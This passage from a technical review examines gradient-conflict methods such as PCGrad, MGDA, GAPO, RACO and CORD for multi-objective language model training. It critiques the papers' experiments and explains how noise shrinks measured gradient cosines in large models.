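This favours objectives whose gradients are large and agree with the rest. For the toy pair, the method would move weight away from safety, which the joint step already harms. It tests the effect of changing the weights, not of removing conflict.

With GRPO, the method reached 83.6% accuracy with responses averaging 650 tokens, and 98.0% of them counted as clear. The most accurate of three fixed weightings also reached 83.6%, but with 831 tokens and 94.8% clarity. Three weightings are a very small sweep, and the training settings mattered as much as the method. In another of the paper's experiments, with a constant learning rate and some other changes, one of these fixed weightings reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and 97.0% clarity, nearly matching the method that changes the weights during training.

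### Tests on language models

Xin and colleagues left open whether their findings apply to reinforcement learning, and Kurin and colleagues covered reinforcement learning only for robots. Lu and Jiang (2026) ran the broadest test on language models in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They compared nine ways of combining rewards, including MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, but not PCGrad or CAGrad.

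The experiments again used accuracy, brevity and clarity as objectives on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, finished at 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone and at 35.9% when trained on all three objectives with equal weights. The special rules did not prevent the loss of accuracy. Every method that learned at all lost at least 10 percentage points from its peak accuracy, and MGDA lost 42 points.

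On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, training with equal weights lost 20 points from its peak, while all four special rules improved all three objectives. This is evidence that the rules can beat equal weights on a language model, but it doesn't show whether other fixed weights would have done as well.

Lu and Jiang also propose a controller that raises an objective's weight when its reward is only weakly related to the combined score. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strongest setting raised accuracy's share of the total weight to 74%. Final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, and the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Giving accuracy a fixed 74% share from the start would help show how much of the change came from adjusting the weights during training and how much from weighting accuracy more heavily. On a separate instruction-following task, they did try unequal fixed weights, which mostly improved one objective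 at the expense of another.

*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) tests a simplified version of PCGrad on models about the size of GPT-2. Adding the gradients, alternating between tasks and using this version of PCGrad gave accuracies within a couple of points of each other on the worst task, and no method was consistently best.

None of these studies compares gradient surgery on a language model with a full sweep of fixed weights at equal compute. The translation experiment by Xin and colleagues comes closest, but it matched training steps per run rather than total compute, and it used small supervised models.

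## Conflict-averse updates in preference training of language models

Researchers first tested PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad on networks small enough that computing a separate gradient for each objective was practical. In a large language model, computing and storing those gradients takes a lot of time and memory, and in reinforcement learning they are also noisy. Developers also often want a particular balance between objectives, which MGDA does not let them set.

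A weighted sum needs one backward pass per batch, however many objectives it combines. A rule that compares gradients usually needs one pass for each objective, and has to store the gradients until it combines them. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so five objectives need about 70. LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed because the gradients cover only the added matrices. In reinforcement learning, the extra passes also take a smaller share of the total time because generating and scoring responses takes the same time either way, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORD*.

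Large batches usually go through the model in pieces, and projecting on each piece can give a different result from projecting once at the end. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is $(4, 0)$ on both halves of a batch, while the safety gradient is $(-1, 1)$ on one half and $(3, 1)$ on the other. The averages are $(4, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which don't conflict, so PCGrad leaves their sum at $(5, 1)$. Applying PCGrad to each half gives $(2, 3)$ and $(7, 1)$, which average to $(4.5, 2)$. Training code should therefore accumulate each objective's gradient over the whole batch before applying PCGrad.

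Scaling down a loss before running MGDA can make the original loss improve faster relative to the other loss. MGDA makes equal progress on the losses it receives, as long as both gradients get some weight. If a developer who cares less about safety multiplies the safety loss by 0.1, the original safety loss will therefore improve ten times as fast as the helpfulness loss.

### GAPO

Li and colleagues' method, GAPO (gradient-adaptive policy optimization), applies MGDA to rescaled gradients:

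$$g_i^N = \frac{g_i}{|g_i|^p}, \qquad d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i^N, \qquad \alpha \text{ minimises } \Bigl|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i^N\Bigr|^2$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, as in MGDA. Setting $p = 1$ gives every gradient length 1, and $p = 2$ replaces each length with its reciprocal.

One of their theorems gives the relative progress of two objectives for very small steps. If both have weights strictly between 0 and 1, then

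$$\frac{\text{progress on objective } i}{\text{progress on objective } j} \to \frac{|g_i|^p}{|g_j|^p}$$

This holds because MGDA's update has equal inner products with the rescaled gradients, and multiplying each product by $|g_i|^p$ gives the inner product with the original gradient. For the toy pair, $p = 1$ gives $d \approx (0.15, 0.35)$, with progress of 0.59 on helpfulness and 0.21 on safety, a ratio of 2.83. With $p = 2$, the update is about $(0.08, 0.12)$ and progress is 0.31 on helpfulness and 0.04 on safety, a ratio of 8 before rounding.

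When the gradients of two objectives conflict, GAPO with $p = 1$ gives the same direction as scaling each gradient to unit length and summing them. With $p = 2$ it gives PCGrad's direction, because PCGrad's progress on each objective is also proportional to the squared length of that objective's gradient. GAPO offers more with three or more objectives, where it still finds a common descent direction if one exists, but Li and colleagues tested it only on helpfulness and harmlessness.

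They favour objectives with larger gradients, on the assumption that a large gradient indicates an underdeveloped objective. Wu and colleagues found that gradient length did not track learning gains across tasks, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

To save memory, GAPO uses the gradients of the last layer in place of those of the whole model, so its theorems cover only that layer. Two objectives can agree in the last layer and conflict in others, so the update may still harm one of them.

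The paper also describes the update inconsistently. The main text combines the rescaled gradients, but an equation in the appendix applies the weights $\alpha_i$ to the original losses. With two objectives and $p = 1$, both weights are always one half, so code that followed the appendix would train on the average of the two losses.

#### Results on Mistral-7B

Li and colleagues ran GAPO with PPO on a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

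| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Safety only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both scores, and most of the gain was in harmlessness. Li and colleagues also evaluated the models on a second set of prompts, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and GAPO led the other methods trained on both objectives there too.

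The loose cost limit makes the comparison with Safe RLHF less informative. Li and colleagues set the limit at zero, but the starting model's average cost was already 1.78 below that. They suspect that this made the weight on harmlessness fall quickly, which would explain why the harmlessness score (the average cost with its sign reversed) barely moved. Safe RLHF met the limit, and a stricter one would have made a better test.

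The scores in the table also come from the same reward and cost models that supplied the training signal, so they may overstate the improvement. As a check, GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the starting model's, on 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. It also rated GAPO with $p = 1$ higher than Safe RLHF, but it rated $p = 2$ much lower than $p = 1$, whereas the reward models had scored the two similarly. All of these results are for one base model, with no measure of variation between training runs.

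The table has no row for a fixed weighted sum. That baseline appears only in the test of P-GAPO, a variant that accepts user weights $\lambda_i$:

$$d = \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{g_i}{|g_i|}$$

P-GAPO drops the MGDA step and its guarantee. With two objectives, it harms objective 2 whenever $\cos\phi < -\lambda_2/\lambda_1$, which for weights of 0.8 and 0.2 means any cosine below −0.25. Li and colleagues compared it with a weighted sum of rewards at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Of the GAPO experiments, this comparison is the closest to a fair test against fixed weights, and it shows only a modest advantage for P-GAPO.

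### RACO

RACO, a method for reward-free alignment by Chen and colleagues, applies CAGrad to DPO losses and replaces the average gradient with one weighted by the user's preferences. They found that ordinary CAGrad can over-correct with this weighted gradient. Its correction favours the objective making the least progress, which is often one to which the user gave a low weight, and can do so strongly enough to override the user's weights.

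RACO limits the correction. Take the toy pair with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, a safety weight of 0.2 and $c = 0.4$. One update goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of preference pairs.
2. Compute the DPO loss and gradient for each objective. The gradients are $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$.
3. Form the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, which is $(3, 0.2)$.
4. Find correction weights $p_i$, non-negative and adding up to 1, that minimise $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,|g_0|\,|G_p|$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. Here all the weight goes to safety, so $p = (0, 1)$.
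5. Clip each correction weight to the user's weight, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$. This gives $(0, 0.2)$.
6. Form the clipped mixture $\tilde G_p = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$, which is $(-0.2, 0.2)$.
7. Set $d = g_0 + c\,|g_0|\,\tilde G_p / |\tilde G_p|$, or $d = g_0$ if the mixture is zero. The result is about $(2.15, 1.05)$.
8. Move the weights against $d$.

With two objectives, step 4 has a closed-form solution that depends only on the inner products between gradients, so it adds little computation beyond that of the gradients themselves.

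The correction raises progress on safety from −2.8 to −1.1, so the model still becomes less safe. Clipping made no difference because step 7 divides by the length of the mixture, which cancels the clipping whenever the whole correction goes to one objective.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which clipping does matter. Two objectives conflict on every preference pair, and the user gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.95. Unclipped CAGrad puts 69% of the correction on the first objective, and the correction points away from the weighted gradient, with a cosine of −0.46. Clipping raises the cosine to 0.98, but the first step no longer improves both objectives. Unclipped CAGrad lowers the first loss from 1.41 to 1.39 and the second from 0.41 to 0.39, while the clipped version raises the first to 1.51 and lowers the second to 0.33.

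#### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns convergence. Let $\mathcal{L}_w$ be the weighted loss and $\ell_w$ the weighted sum of the upper limits on how fast each loss's gradient can change. If $\eta \leq 1/\ell_w$ and $c < 1$, every limit point of training is both a stationary point of $\mathcal{L}_w$ and Pareto stationary, and after $T$ steps

$$\min_{t < T} |\nabla \mathcal{L}_w(\theta_t)|^2 \leq \frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1 - c^2)\,T}$$

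The proof uses the same argument as CAGrad's. The bound is tightest at $c = 0$, which is ordinary training on the weighted sum, so the theorem shows that the correction is safe but not that it helps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas the method estimates them from small batches.

The second theorem covers two objectives and says that clipping can speed up training. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the correction and $g_0$. One step is guaranteed to lower the weighted loss by at least $\eta\,|g_0|^2\,\Gamma(\rho)$, where

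$$\Gamma(\rho) = 1 - \frac{s}{2}\,(1 + c^2) + (1 - s)\,c\rho, \qquad s = \eta\,\ell_w$$

Clipping changes $\rho$ to $\tilde\rho$, which is never smaller, and for $s < 1$ the guarantee improves by

$$\Gamma(\tilde\rho) - \Gamma(\rho) = (1 - s)\,c\,(\tilde\rho - \rho) \geq 0$$

The improvement is strict if the gradients are not parallel, both correction weights are positive, and they differ from the user's weights.

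Clipping speeds up CAGrad by moving the ratio $p_1/p_2$ towards the user's ratio $w_1/w_2$, which makes the update more like a weighted-sum step. If the two ratios were equal, the correction would be parallel to $g_0$, and RACO would take an ordinary weighted-sum step made longer by a factor of $1 + c$. In the example with two fully opposed objectives, the weighted loss after 100 steps was 0.27 with CAGrad, 0.22 with clipping and 0.20 with plain gradient descent.

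#### Summaries

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had labelled which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one was automatically labelled more concise. The two labels conflicted on 60% of the pairs, where people had preferred the longer summary.

The measure of success was how strongly the model preferred the winning summary in each of 2,000 held-out pairs. Each pair scores $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the log probability of the winner minus that of the loser. On a reversed pair, where the quality and conciseness labels have opposite winners, the two scores always add up to 1, so any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. A model can therefore raise the combined score only on pairs where the labels agree.

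When the user weights were unequal, RACO improved both scores. Training on a weighted DPO loss generally improved the favoured objective at the expense of the other, as did AMoPO, which adjusts the weights during training. This difference alone is weak evidence for RACO, because RACO's correction changes the effective weights. In the toy example, the user's weights make safety count a quarter as much as helpfulness, but RACO's update matches a weighted sum in which safety counts 1.3 times as much as helpfulness.

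Comparing whole trade-off curves avoids this problem. With five weightings per method, RACO had the outermost curve on both models. It also had the better curve when two older, smaller models scored generated summaries for quality and faithfulness to the original post. Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and had less effect near 0.5.

These experiments are a fairer test than GAPO's because they compare the conflict-averse update with a sweep of fixed weights. However, Chen and colleagues tuned $c$ for each group of models, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8, but mostly used a software library's default training settings. They don't report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the curves would shift with a different random seed.

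#### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The safety experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. RACO gave the better trade-off in each case, as scored by the reward and cost models released with the safety data. In one selected example, a user announces a plan to break the brakes on someone's bike. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the AMoPO model's response praised the plan, while the RACO model's response told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the person.

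The results were less clear when GPT-5.1 judged RACO's responses against those of the two baselines, at three weightings on each of the four models. RACO won less than half of the comparisons in 6 of these 24 match-ups, with a low of 43.37%. All six were on the Qwen base model or the instruction-tuned Gemma model, at helpfulness weights of 0.2 or 0.5. Chen and colleagues attribute these low win rates to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first. At high harmlessness weights, RACO was slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful.

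The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, the number of red-team prompts in Safe RLHF's evaluation. With so few prompts, a win rate between about 39% and 61% is compatible with no real difference. Most of the 24 win rates fall in that range, including all six losses. Most of the clear wins were on the instruction-tuned Qwen model and the Gemma base model.

### Projecting noisy gradients

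PCGrad treats each measured gradient as exact. In GRPO a gradient comes from a limited sample of prompts and responses, so part of any measured conflict may be noise. If a gradient is poorly estimated and PCGrad removes the part of another gradient that opposes it, PCGrad can discard useful signal to protect a direction that the next batch would not reproduce.

*On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (Qiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this hard projection with a partial one, called probabilistic conflict resolution (PCR). PCR addresses conflict between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, rather than between two rewards. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the gradients of these two terms persistently opposed each other in many of the middle and later MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately.

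Let $g_r$ be the reward gradient and $g_k$ the penalty gradient, with estimated noise variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_k^2$. When they conflict, PCR updates along

$$d = g_r - a\,\frac{g_r \cdot g_k}{|g_k|^2}\,g_k, \qquad a = \frac{1/\sigma_k^2}{1/\sigma_r^2 + 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

If the penalty gradient is much more precise than the reward gradient, $a$ is close to 1 and PCR removes nearly all of the opposing part. If the penalty gradient is much noisier, $a$ is close to 0 and PCR leaves the reward gradient almost unchanged.

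Suppose $g_r = (4, 0)$ and $g_k = (-1, 1)$. Full projection gives $(2, 2)$. With equal variances, $a$ is 0.5 and the update is $(3, 1)$. If the penalty gradient has nine times the variance, $a$ is 0.1 and the update is $(3.8, 0.2)$. The last two updates increase the penalty, so PCR by design allows some movement away from the reference model.

Qiang and colleagues prove that this choice of $a$ minimises the expected squared error along the line of conflict. With equal variances of 1, the error is 0.5 for PCR and 1 for both full projection and no projection. The result depends on the questionable assumption that noise in the penalty gradient measures how far the weights should move against the penalty. A developer may be happy to relax a penalty even when its gradient is measured precisely. The proof also treats the measured direction of $g_k$ as exact, although error in that direction is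 a large part of the case against hard projection.

To save computation, they apply PCR only to the MLP layers and use the ordinary sum for the others. In their tests, this worked about as well as applying PCR to every layer. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, PCR beat GRPO by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points on two 1.5-billion-parameter models and one 7-billion-parameter model. It beat the strongest competing method by about one point.

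The main comparison leaves out PCGrad, the method whose weakness motivates the work. In a separate test, setting $a$ automatically worked better than fixing it at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. This supports adjusting the strength of the projection, but the test did not include full projection, which would correspond to $a = 1$.

#### Conflict between prompts

In *GUPO*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the gradients of different prompts in the same GRPO batch. They estimate how uncertain each prompt's gradient is and give less weight to the uncertain ones. Of 563 pairs of prompts, 46.5% had gradients with negative cosine similarity, slightly less than the half expected from random directions. Batches with more conflict tended to produce less useful updates.

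GUPO's best setting splits 90% of the weight equally among prompts, as GRPO does, and adjusts only the remaining 10%. Its gains of 1.8 to 3.0 points over GRPO are surprisingly large for such a small change.

Qiang's and Guo's teams share members, and their papers report identical scores for several baselines, so their results can be roughly compared, though neither paper does so. On the five benchmarks both papers use, GUPO's average is 0.1 points higher than PCR's on one of the smaller models, 0.8 higher on the other and 0.6 lower on the largest. The two methods address different conflicts but improved the same baseline by similar amounts. The benefit may come mostly from handling noise better, but neither study tested this.

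### Protecting one objective

CORD keeps one gradient intact and projects only the other. If $a$ is the protected gradient and $b$ the other one, then under conflict

$$d = a + b - \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|^2}\,a$$

The protected objective makes the same first-order progress as it would alone, since $a \cdot d = |a|^2$, but the other objective has no such guarantee. In the toy pair, protecting safety gives $(1, 3)$, which improves both objectives. Protecting helpfulness gives $(4, 1)$, which has an inner product of −3 with the safety gradient and is worse for safety than the plain sum. SafeGrad, a method for safe fine-tuning, protects only the safety gradient.

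The choice also changes how weights work, because a protected objective can have a large effect on the other one even when its weight is tiny. Multiplying the safety loss by 0.001 does not change the direction of its gradient, so if safety is protected, the projection still turns the helpfulness gradient from $(4, 0)$ into $(2, 2)$.

Yu and colleagues tested CORD on Qwen2.5-3B agents trained with both GRPO and distillation from a copy of the model that sees extra advice. They protected the reward gradient. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, CORD raised the success rate by 1.5, 15.9 and 3.9 percentage points in three training set-ups. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate changed by 3.6, −0.3 and 3.9 points.

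They also ran PCGrad on WebShop with two weights on the distillation loss. At a weight of 0.001, PCGrad scored 63.1%, higher than every version of CORD. At 0.005, it scored 58.9%, lower than all of them. The plain sum scored 55.8% and 56.8% respectively, so projection helped at both weights.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the reported spread covers only repeated evaluations of the finished model. Two of the paper's WebShop experiments appear to use the same settings, with a distillation weight of 0.005 and the reward gradient protected, but their success rates are 61.85% and 55.55%. This 6.3-point gap is larger than any of CORD's WebShop gains in the main comparison, so most of the rankings could be due to chance. The 15.9-point gain on ALFWorld is harder to attribute to chance.

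### Acting before the gradient

A method can also detect conflict from the rewards, without computing a separate gradient for each one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *GD2PO*, which builds on GDPO, a method that computes a separate advantage for each reward. In GRPO, a response's advantage multiplies the gradient of its log probability. If one reward gives a response a positive advantage and another gives it a negative one, their gradients for that response therefore point in exactly opposite directions.

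The strict version of GD²PO drops every such response. A milder version computes how much of the signal survives when the advantages $A_i$ are added:

$$\frac{\bigl|\sum_i w_i A_i\bigr|}{\sum_i |w_i A_i|}$$

It keeps a response only if this ratio is above a threshold. With equal weights, a response with advantages of 1 and −0.8 has a ratio of 0.11, while one with advantages of 1 and −0.1 has a ratio of 0.82. A threshold of 0.5 would drop the first response and keep the second.

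GD²PO then multiplies each prompt's update by the share of its responses that were kept. The dropped responses already contribute nothing to the update, so this share reduces it twice. A prompt that keeps 2 of its 8 responses has about a sixteenth of the influence of one that keeps all 8, if the kept responses are otherwise similar.

On the firework request, a full answer would probably score above average for helpfulness and below average for safety, and a flat refusal would do the opposite. The strict filter drops both responses. It keeps responses that are better than average on both measures, such as a refusal that offers useful alternatives, and responses that are worse on both. This could teach the model to write the kind of reply that Yuan and colleagues wanted. But if the model never produces such a reply, it may learn nothing from the prompts where helpfulness and safety are hardest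 to reconcile.

Liu and colleagues report that GD²PO outperformed GRPO and GDPO on tool use and on helpfulness and safety. The filter does not remove all conflict, because responses to different prompts can still produce opposing gradients even when the rewards agree on each response.

*ConGrad* (2025) instead filters preference pairs for multilingual preference training. It keeps the pairs whose gradients align with a combined direction of improvement across the languages. This can detect conflicts between different prompts, but unlike GD²PO, it has to compute gradients to decide which pairs to keep.

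## What gradient cosine similarity means in models with billions of parameters

PCGrad and many related methods change an update only when a measured cosine is negative. In large models the measured cosine is often within 0.01 of zero. A value that small can mean that two objectives barely interact, or that noise has hidden a strong relationship between them.

### Cosines between random directions

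Take two random directions in $d$ dimensions and rotate them together until the first lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first entry of the second vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

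$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same rate for vectors whose entries are independent with an average of zero.

With two weights, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the toy pair's cosine of −0.71 would be unremarkable. The standard deviation falls to about 0.0003 for a LoRA adapter with ten million weights and about 0.00003 for a model with one billion. About 95% of random pairs would have cosines within 0.0006 of zero in the adapter and within 0.00006 in the full model. At any model size, half of all random pairs have a negative cosine and therefore conflict.

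Cosines between real gradients vary more than those between random directions because some weights receive much larger gradients than others. If the whole gradient were spread evenly over 10,000 of the adapter's ten million weights, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 0.01 instead of 0.0003. Gradients for different tasks can also share a direction, because the tasks use the same network and often similar text. *TFGN* (2026) reports an average absolute cosine of 0.418 between gradients for Python and JavaScript in a model of about 398 million parameters, compared with about 0.00005 for random directions.

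Adding dimensions does not lower the cosine similarity between vectors that share a direction. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) simulated pairs of noisy copies of one vector, and their cosine similarity stayed high as the number of dimensions grew. *Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026) nevertheless assumes that gradients for different tokens are nearly perpendicular, partly on the grounds that any two distinct gradients in billions of dimensions must be. Its other reason, that different tokens use different parts of the network, might be true, but researchers would have to measure it.

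The cosine between gradients from two batches of the same objective is a better baseline, and it can also be negative. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer et al., 2023) compared multi-task with single-task training and found no evidence that poorly aligned gradients are a problem unique to multi-task learning.

### How noise shrinks a measured cosine

Suppose a batch gives the estimate $\hat g_i = g_i + \xi_i$, where $g_i$ is the true gradient and $\xi_i$ is noise that averages to zero. If the noise for two objectives is independent, it does not change the average inner product, but it does make both vectors longer:

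$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1 \cdot \hat g_2] = g_1 \cdot g_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}|\hat g_i|^2 = |g_i|^2 + \mathbb{E}|\xi_i|^2$$

The measured cosine $c_{12}$ is therefore too close to zero:

$$c_{12} \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cos\phi, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{|g_i|}{\sqrt{|g_i|^2 + \mathbb{E}|\xi_i|^2}}$$

Two independent batches of objective $i$ have the same true gradient, so the cosine between them, $c_{ii}$, is about $\lambda_i^2$. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two within-objective cosines removes the shrinkage:

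$$\cos\phi \approx \frac{c_{12}}{\sqrt{c_{11}\, c_{22}}}$$

Suppose the toy gradients come from a much larger model, where noise raises the squared length of the helpfulness gradient from 16 to 64 and that of the safety gradient from 2 to 32. Then $\lambda_1$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.25, and the measured cosine is about −0.09 instead of −0.71. The within-objective cosines are 0.25 and 0.0625, and the square root of their product is 0.125. Dividing −0.09 by 0.125 recovers the true cosine of −0.71, apart from rounding.

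Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904. *When Does Training on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?* (Ji, 2026) applied it to a LoRA adapter for an image generator. Without the correction, the measured gap between gradients from full-size and slightly smaller images fell from 0.100 with 4 random noise draws to 0.035 with 8. In a check on a harder case, the corrected gap hardly changed with the number of draws. As the number of draws grew, the cosine between two estimates of the same full-size gradient approached 1.005 (95% interval 0.994 to 1.016), so noise explained essentially all of the difference when the measured cosine was below 1.

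The correction can give misleading results if both objectives' gradients are computed on the same prompts, because their noise may then be correlated. It is also unstable when a within-objective cosine is close to zero.

### Image understanding and image generation

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, measured both kinds of cosine on Janus-Pro, a family of open models that answer questions about images and generate images. They trained the models with DPO for both abilities, using a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the shared language model. Before training, they computed gradients on 200 minibatches at each of two model sizes. Each minibatch contained one preference pair per task.

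| Measurement | 7B model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between the tasks | −0.0001 | −0.003 |
| Minibatches with a negative cosine | 47.5% | 79.8% |
| Mean cosine within understanding | 0.040 | Not reported |
| Mean cosine within generation | 0.006 | Not reported |
| Length of generation gradient relative to understanding | About 14 times | About 11 times |

Rao and Rachuri conclude that the two tasks' true gradients in the 7B model are perpendicular, because both within-task cosines are clearly above zero and the cosine between the tasks is not. But noise shrinks all three cosines, and the within-task ones are already very low, so one would expect a cosine close to zero between the tasks even if their true gradients were moderately aligned or opposed.

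They do not apply the noise correction. Applying it to their unrounded within-task figures gives

$$\frac{-0.0001}{\sqrt{0.0405 \times 0.0063}} \approx -0.006$$

The corrected cosine is very uncertain. The cosines between the tasks had a standard deviation of 0.0029, so the standard error of their mean is about 0.0002. That alone gives the corrected value a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to 0.02. The within-generation cosine is also imprecise, and if it is truly near the bottom of its own range, the corrected range widens to about −0.06 to 0.04. The 7B gradients therefore seem close to perpendicular, but the experiment is far less precise than the raw figure of −0.0001 suggests.

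The 1B result is harder to dismiss because 79.8% of 200 minibatches had negative cosines. If the true cosine were zero, about half would be negative, and the difference is far larger than chance would explain. If the 1B model had the same within-task cosines as the 7B model, correcting its mean cosine of −0.003 would give about −0.19, a moderate conflict.

#### Why PCGrad does almost nothing

When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes a fraction of each equal to the absolute value of their cosine similarity. On a 7B minibatch with a cosine of −0.003, about one standard deviation from the mean, it removes 0.3% of each gradient. If the generation gradient is 14 times as long as the understanding gradient, following their plain sum makes about 96% of the first-order progress on understanding that following the understanding gradient alone would make. PCGrad raises this to nearly 100%. It changes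 nothing on the roughly half of minibatches where the gradients don't conflict. The 14-fold difference in length remains, so the update still points almost entirely in the generation direction.

Rao and Rachuri attribute the 14-fold difference in gradient norm mainly to response length. An image takes 576 tokens and an answer takes about 30 to 100. DPO sums the log probabilities of all tokens, so longer responses tend to produce larger gradients. If the loss averages over tokens instead, longer responses have smaller gradients. Noise also accounts for part of the difference. Multiplying each norm by the square root of its within-task cosine gives a ratio of about 5 between the norms of the true gradients, again with wide uncertainty.

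After 1,000 training steps on the 7B model, training on understanding alone raised the score for answering questions from 2.49 to 2.75, on a scale of 0 to 6. Joint training with equal weights left it at 2.49, and PCGrad reached 2.51. Three ways of balancing the gradient lengths reached 2.50 to 2.53. None of these joint results differs reliably from the starting score. Rao and Rachuri call the imbalance in gradient lengths the dominant cause of interference, but correcting it recovered little of the lost gain.

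Generation never improved, even when trained alone. Its DPO loss ended at 0.691, barely below the 0.693 of a model with no preference between the two images. The large generation gradients therefore contained little that the model could learn from.

### Measuring only the weights that alignment changed

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used cosines to study why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. They compared the gradient $g$ of each training example with the direction from the safety-trained weights back to the pretrained ones:

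$$r = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

Over the whole model, the cosines were only about 0.006, which the paper attributes to high dimension. But in a model with 1.5 billion weights, the cosine between two random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.00003, so 0.006 is small but too large to be due to chance.

To get a clearer signal, they restricted the cosine to the weights that alignment training had changed most. Within a chosen set of weights $S$, let $I_k$ be the $k$ positions where $r$ has its largest entries, ignoring sign. Their measure, TopK-Cosine, is

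$$\text{TopK-Cos}(g, r; S, k) = \frac{g_{I_k} \cdot r_{I_k}}{|g_{I_k}|\,|r_{I_k}|}$$

with $k = 1000$. They computed it on 500 examples from Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and compared the fifth with the longest gradients with the middle fifth. The last column of the table gives the correlation between an example's gradient length and its cosine.

| Model and weights | Longest gradients | Middle gradients | Correlation |
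|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention values | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention output | 0.276 | 0.244 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5, middle layers | −0.004 | −0.004 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, last layer, MLP | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, last layer, attention values | −0.029 | −0.033 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, middle layers | −0.020 | −0.024 | 0.03 |

The correlations are modest. At the largest, 0.41, gradient length accounts for about 17% of the variation in the cosine. The effect also appears in different parts of the two models. The paper labels the Qwen model 7B in its main text and 1.5B in its appendix.

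Computing the cosine over only selected weights can make it larger without making it stronger evidence that the gradients are aligned. For the attention-value weights in Qwen's last layer, the cosine rose from 0.029 over all weights to 0.119 over the selected 1,000. That matrix has about 390,000 weights in the 1.5B model, so the cosine between random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.0016 over all of them and 0.032 over 1,000. The unrestricted cosine is therefore 18 standard deviations above zero, while the restricted one is less than 4.

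The sign of the cosine is a bigger problem. Training moves against the gradient, so with $g$ and $r$ defined as in the paper, a positive cosine means that a step moves these weights away from the pretrained model. Bach and colleagues instead take it to mean that training on an example reverses alignment, which would be correct if they had used the negative gradient. With either sign, the study compares a gradient with a past change in the weights, so it does not measure conflict between two objectives.

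### Other choices that change the number

A cosine over several layers is a weighted average of the cosines in each layer, and layers where both gradients are long count most. Suppose one layer has a cosine of 0.5 and both gradients have length 3 there, while a second has a cosine of −0.5 and both have length 1. The overall cosine is 0.4, which hides the conflict in the second layer. With LoRA, one of the two matrices in each pair usually starts at zero, so the other's gradient is zero at first and doesn't affect the cosine.

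Batch size changes a measured cosine even when the true gradients stay the same. Averaging $n$ independent examples divides the squared noise by $n$, which turns a one-example within-task cosine of $c$ into

$$\frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

For the 7B Janus-Pro model, using batches of 32 pairs instead of single pairs would raise the within-task cosines from 0.040 and 0.006 to about 0.57 and 0.17. The measured cosine between the tasks would then be about 20 times as large.

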